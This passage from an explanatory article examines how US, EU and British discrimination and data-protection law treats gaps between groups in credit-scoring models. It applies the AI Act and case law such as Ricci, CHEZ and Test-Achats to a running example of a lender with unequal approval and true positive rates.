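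The CFPB relies on a congressional committee's explanation that the exception was for people who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit". Its critics find this inconsistent, because the CFPB gave little weight to committee reports that supported disparate impact. The ban on using race or sex doesn't apply to programs that governments authorize or that non-profit organizations run. On 25 August 2026, however, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had urged lenders to create special purpose programs (NCUA, *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission*, 2026).

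A lender can still design a product for people with thin credit files or people whose past lenders don't report to credit bureaus. The revised commentary gives both as examples. If everyone with a thin file can apply, the lender isn't using a protected characteristic and doesn't need the exception.

### State law

States can enforce their own discrimination laws regardless of what federal agencies decide. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its models for disparate impact and had used a variable based on the average default rate at an applicant's college. This variable allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms.

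A college's default rate might well help predict repayment, but it is the same for everyone who attended, so good borrowers from a college with many defaults look riskier than they are. Corbett-Davies and Goel's bank made the same mistake in a more extreme form by scoring people only by neighbourhood. The settlement concerned approvals and loan terms, and didn't require equal true positive rates.

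New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025. It applies to lending and other activities, and it addresses automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association objects that the rule forces lenders to make race-conscious choices.

The association has a point, because a lender can't know whether its model has a disparate impact without estimating its applicants' race. Whether it must also consider race when it lends depends on how it responds to the result. A lender that sets a different cut-off for one race plainly considers race, while one that buys rent records and uses them for every applicant does so much less, even if a racial gap prompted the purchase.

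### Using group data to test, choose or train a model

Testing is the least controversial use of race data. Regulation B lets lenders ask about race to test their own compliance, and ECOA keeps the results of some self-tests confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. That protection probably doesn't cover race estimates made from names and addresses already in loan files, because it is meant for tests that create new information. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use such estimates. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The FTC calls "race-based analysis of outcomes" pernicious. Federal law doesn't seem to prohibit the analysis, but lenders have no official assurance that it is allowed.

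Choosing a model for its smaller disparity is more contentious. Opponents cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few black candidates had passed. The Supreme Court called this disparate treatment and held that an employer could discard results for this reason only with strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

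Supporters of model searches cite the same decision, because the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A lender that compares models before using any of them hasn't taken a loan away from anyone, and whichever model it picks will score each applicant without using race.

In the running example, two candidate models earned the same profit, but one approved 60 more people in A and the other approved 60 more in B. An opponent could argue that a lender choosing the second for its smaller gap has refused those 60 people in A because of race. A supporter could reply that the lender had to choose one of the models and that nobody in A was entitled to the other. The supporter's argument is stronger before the lender starts using a model, since replacing one already in use looks more like *Ricci*. It is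 weaker if the fairer model is less accurate. Outside mortgages, the CFPB's rule also makes the exception in *Ricci* harder to invoke, because it weakens a lender's argument that ECOA exposed it to a disparate impact claim.

Training a model with a penalty on the gap carries more legal risk, even if the model never sees race when it makes a decision. Song and colleagues showed that the best such model raises the scores of people whose files look typical of the disadvantaged group. This is close to the new commentary's description of a neutral criterion that acts as a proxy and is intended to advantage people by race. A lender could reply that it only wanted to treat creditworthy applicants accurately, but this would be more convincing if the penalty also improved predictions for new applicants.

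### What a lender can do about a gap

The table applies these rules to the adjustments described earlier. It assumes that the groups are races or sexes, and that the lender starts with a gap of 20 points and a profit of 520.

| Adjustment | Gap | Profit | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add data that sorts the 60% band in B | 5 points | 570 | Lawful if the lender uses the data for everyone |
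| Choose the model that sorts part of B's 60% band | 11 points | 550 | Defensible, but disputed |
| Lower the cut-off to 60% for everyone | 10 points | 200 | Lawful |
| Train with a penalty on the gap | Depends on the penalty | Depends on the penalty | Uncertain |
| Lower the cut-off to 60% for B only | 0 | 320 | Disparate treatment |
| Refuse a random quarter of A's 90% band | 0 | 440 | Disparate treatment |

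The lender should first check whether its staff apply the policy evenly. If they override refusals more often for applicants in group A, the lender may already be committing disparate treatment, which it can stop without a new model.

The lender can then look for better data. The five-point gap in the table is optimistic because it depends on the new data revealing nothing about A. Suppose the lender invites everyone in the 60% band to submit rent records, and in both groups the records identify half who repay 90% of the time and half who repay 30% of the time. The lender approves 60 more people in A and 100 more in B. The true positive rates rise to 87.5% in A and 75% in B, a gap of 12.5 points, and profit rises to 600. Everyone gets the same treatment, and B gains more because more of its applicants were in the band.

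If two models perform equally well, the lender can choose the one with the smaller gap. Its position is stronger if it compares them before using either, tests them on new data and records why it considers them equally good. A mortgage lender, or a lender in a state that recognizes disparate impact, has another reason to do this, because a challenger might otherwise find the model with the smaller gap first.

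Any gap that remains is hard to remove lawfully. The lender can lower the cut-off for everyone and accept the losses, or keep looking for information that identifies good borrowers. It can't approve a woman with a score of 60% and refuse a man with the same score, even if no other change would give an equal chance of a loan to women and men who would repay.

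## What European Union and British law requires

Applicants in the European Union and Britain can still challenge a lender whose neutral policy disadvantages one sex or ethnic group, a kind of claim that US federal agencies are abandoning. Once an applicant shows the disadvantage, the lender has to justify the policy. No law in either place requires equal true positive rates, but a lender with a gap in those rates like the one in the running example could have to justify its policy without the evidence to do so.

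### Credit scoring under the AI Act

Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except for systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's published examples include a credit agency's score that another company uses to decide on a loan, but leave out systems that only value collateral, monitor existing loans or sort customers for marketing.

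Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. A lender that builds its own model is both the provider and the "deployer", the Act's word for a user. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

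Article 10 requires providers to identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance, and the missing repayment records of refused applicants could well be one such gap. Providers must also give special attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as happens whenever a lender trains a new model on the loans its old model approved.

These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. This gives lenders a small reason not to fix an old model, since a redesign that closed a gap between groups could bring it under the Act.

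### When a lender may use sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a lender can compare men with women, or younger applicants with older ones, under the ordinary rules.

The lender needs an exception to process data on ethnicity. Article 4a, which the July regulation added to the AI Act, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces a similar provision in Article 10 and also covers deployers, though it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. Providers can use it now because EU legislators wanted them to be able to prepare before their duties begin.

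To use the sensitive data, the lender must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't work, and must record why it needed the sensitive data. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. Having to keep the data from other parties could make it awkward to hire an outside auditor.

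Article 4a doesn't require applicants to state their ethnicity. A lender that instead estimates it from names and addresses probably still needs the article's exception. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian register of officials' interests, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal sexual orientation. The same reasoning should apply to ethnicity.

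### No required fairness metric

The AI Act requires providers to state in their technical documentation which metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric. The example lender could therefore report that its scores are calibrated within both groups and omit its true positive rates. A regulator might still find this inadequate, because Article 10 addresses prohibited discrimination, which calibrated scores can produce.

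A European standard on bias is still in draft. Its summary, in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists "concepts, measures and requirements" but doesn't name a metric. It describes the standard as covering bias that is unwanted under the provider's and deployer's own specification, which suggests that companies will keep much of the choice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

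The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity, but doesn't require any of them.

Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, lenders must "detect and prevent bias in the credit decision-making process" (as quoted in the Open Risk Manual's *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting*) and document how they do so. The passages on bias don't specify how to measure it.

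### Indirect discrimination in credit

EU equality law distinguishes direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The criterion is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

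The Court of Justice applied this test in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering, while customers elsewhere could easily read theirs. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the national court had to decide whether less harmful methods would work and, if not, whether the disadvantage was still out of proportion to the aim.

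An EU directive from 2000 prohibits ethnic discrimination in services, including credit, and one from 2004 prohibits sex discrimination in them. The directive covering age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies only to work. The new Consumer Credit Directive fills much of this gap for consumer loans. Since 20 November 2026, the conditions for getting credit may not discriminate on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including these four. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify the difference. Some national laws are stricter.

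EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal in Britain. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, and the Court of Justice doubted that the difference was large enough to indicate indirect sex discrimination. In the running example, B's approval rate is 62.5% of A's and its true positive rate is 75% of A's, so B's disadvantage is larger on either measure.

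A court would probably look first at approval rates, and consider repayment when the lender tried to justify differences in them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) raise a more fundamental objection in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, arguing that criteria such as equal opportunity take existing inequality as given, whereas EU law aims to reduce it. Equal opportunity does take existing inequality as given, but the justification test also lets a lender rely on real differences in risk.

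### Separate scores and cut-offs after Test-Achats

The 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries exempt insurers that could prove with accurate statistics that sex was a determining factor in risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exemption on narrow grounds. The court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes and aimed at equal premiums, so an exemption with no end date contradicted that aim.

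*Test-Achats* didn't concern loans, but the directive's general ban on direct sex discrimination covers them and has no exception for accurate statistics. A European lender therefore couldn't add sex to its score, even if this made the score calibrated for both men and women. The Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow factors correlated with sex if they are real risk factors in their own right, such as engine size in car insurance. A lender could similarly use income or existing debts, subject to the test for indirect discrimination.

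A Finnish tribunal reached a similar result on credit in 2018. A company had refused a man credit after scoring him on his sex, age, first language and place of residence, without checking his own income or payment record. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found discrimination, although the score was based on statistics about how often people with those characteristics defaulted.

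A lower cut-off for women would also be direct discrimination unless it counted as positive action. The directive lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, so a lender would first need support in national law. That support might not be enough, because the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred less qualified women for university jobs in *Abrahamsson* (2000). Approving every woman with a score of 60% and refusing every man with that score seems similar to that rule.

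The Consumer Credit Directive is also an obstacle to separate cut-offs by ethnicity, because it bars special categories of data from creditworthiness assessments. Article 4a wouldn't help much, because it covers bias detection and correction under strict limits, and the lender would need to know the ethnicity of every new applicant to apply separate cut-offs. Age-specific scores are more likely to be lawful, since the lender may be able to justify them with objective evidence about risk.

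### Contesting a refusal

The GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so in those cases the restriction applies to the agency.

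In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, people assessed by an automated system have the right to receive an explanation, put their own case and ask for a human review.

These rights help an applicant find a mistake in their file but reveal little about how the lender treats different groups. Someone in B's 60% band might learn that a short credit history lowered their score, but not that the lender approves 60% of B's repayers and 80% of A's.

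An equality body may be better placed to find out, because the amended AI Act lets authorities that enforce non-discrimination law obtain a system's documentation through the regulator that supervises it. Under *Danfoss* (1989), an employer whose pay system is wholly opaque must prove that the system doesn't discriminate if women earn less on average. A court could apply the same rule to a lender whose credit model is opaque.

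### The law in Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, defines indirect discrimination much as EU law does. To justify a challenged policy, the lender must show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In services such as credit, the Act protects race, sex, disability, religion, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and, for adults, age.

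A special rule for financial services lets a lender use age to assess risk if the information is relevant and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. A separate score for people under 25 could therefore be lawful, but a separate score for women would be direct discrimination, which a lender can't justify by showing that the score is accurate.

*Essop v Home Office* (2017) makes it easier to challenge complex models. Black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they didn't have to explain the gap. Similarly, a borrower challenging a model with thousands of variables wouldn't have to work out which ones caused the gap.

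Britain may allow more positive action than the EU. The Equality Act permits proportionate measures to help a group overcome a disadvantage, and in 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a charity's policy of reserving its social housing for Orthodox Jews. A lender could cite that case to support a lower cut-off for B, but 80 of the 200 extra borrowers would default, which makes the cut-off harder to defend as a proportionate way to help.

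British data protection law has an exception that lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor "equality of opportunity or treatment". The exception doesn't cover using the data for decisions about a particular person. A lender can therefore use ethnic data to audit its approvals, but can't rely on this exception to use the data when choosing an applicant's cut-off.

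The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, relies mainly on its general rules. Its Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm might be failing to act in good faith if its algorithms embed bias and produce systematically worse outcomes for some groups without an objective justification. The Duty doesn't set a metric for comparing groups or a maximum gap between them.

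The FCA's literature review on bias in supervised machine learning (2024) identifies past decisions, historical exclusion and unrepresentative samples as the main sources of bias. It also warns that technical fixes need human judgement about the context. In a later online experiment on explanations of AI-assisted credit decisions, the FCA found that people's ability to spot a mistake depended on how the explanation was presented and on the kind of mistake. A right to an explanation may therefore not always help people spot mistakes.

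### What the example lender would have to justify

Suppose A is men and B is women, and a refused woman sues under EU or British law. The approval rates of 64% and 40% would probably be enough to require the lender to justify its policy. The true positive rates of 80% and 60% would strengthen her claim, because they show a gap even among applicants who would repay, so the lender could not defend its refusals just by saying that fewer women would repay.

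The lender's aim should be to avoid loans likely to go unpaid, because courts in both systems are wary of defences based on cost alone and this aim also protects borrowers. The lender would then have to show that its score and its 90% cut-off serve that aim.

The lender's repayment records show that 90% of men and 90% of women in the top band repay. This supports the score but doesn't justify the cut-off. The lender has to prove that the people it refused in the 60% band are too risky, and it has no repayment records for them. This problem, known as selective labels, usually affects the auditor, but here it hurts the lender. If women in that band repaid 85% of the time, their loans would be profitable and the defence would fail.

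The lender could get evidence from older loans, other lenders' records or a small trial. Suppose it approves 50 randomly chosen men and 50 randomly chosen women from the 60% band, and 30 in each group repay. The 95% range for each group's repayment rate is about 46% to 74%, which is below the 80% break-even rate. The trial would cost the lender about 100, but it would support the cut-off for both groups.

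The lender may find it harder to show that the cut-off is necessary. A claimant could point to the rent records from the earlier example, which narrowed the gap and raised profit by 80. If the records cost less than that, the lender has no obvious reason to leave them out. The claimant could also propose the equally profitable model that sorts women in the 60% band instead of men. The lender should therefore keep evidence of why it rejected any data or model that would have narrowed the gap.

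A claimant could also propose a 60% cut-off for everyone. The lender has a good answer, because the change would increase defaulting borrowers from 104 to 232 and close only half the gap.

A trial on the 30% band would be harder to run. The Consumer Credit Directive allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. A lender could argue this for applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, but it is implausible at 30%. FCA rules also require British lenders to assess whether applicants can afford to repay. For applicants in the 30% band, a lender would have to rely on its own past loans or on other lenders' records.
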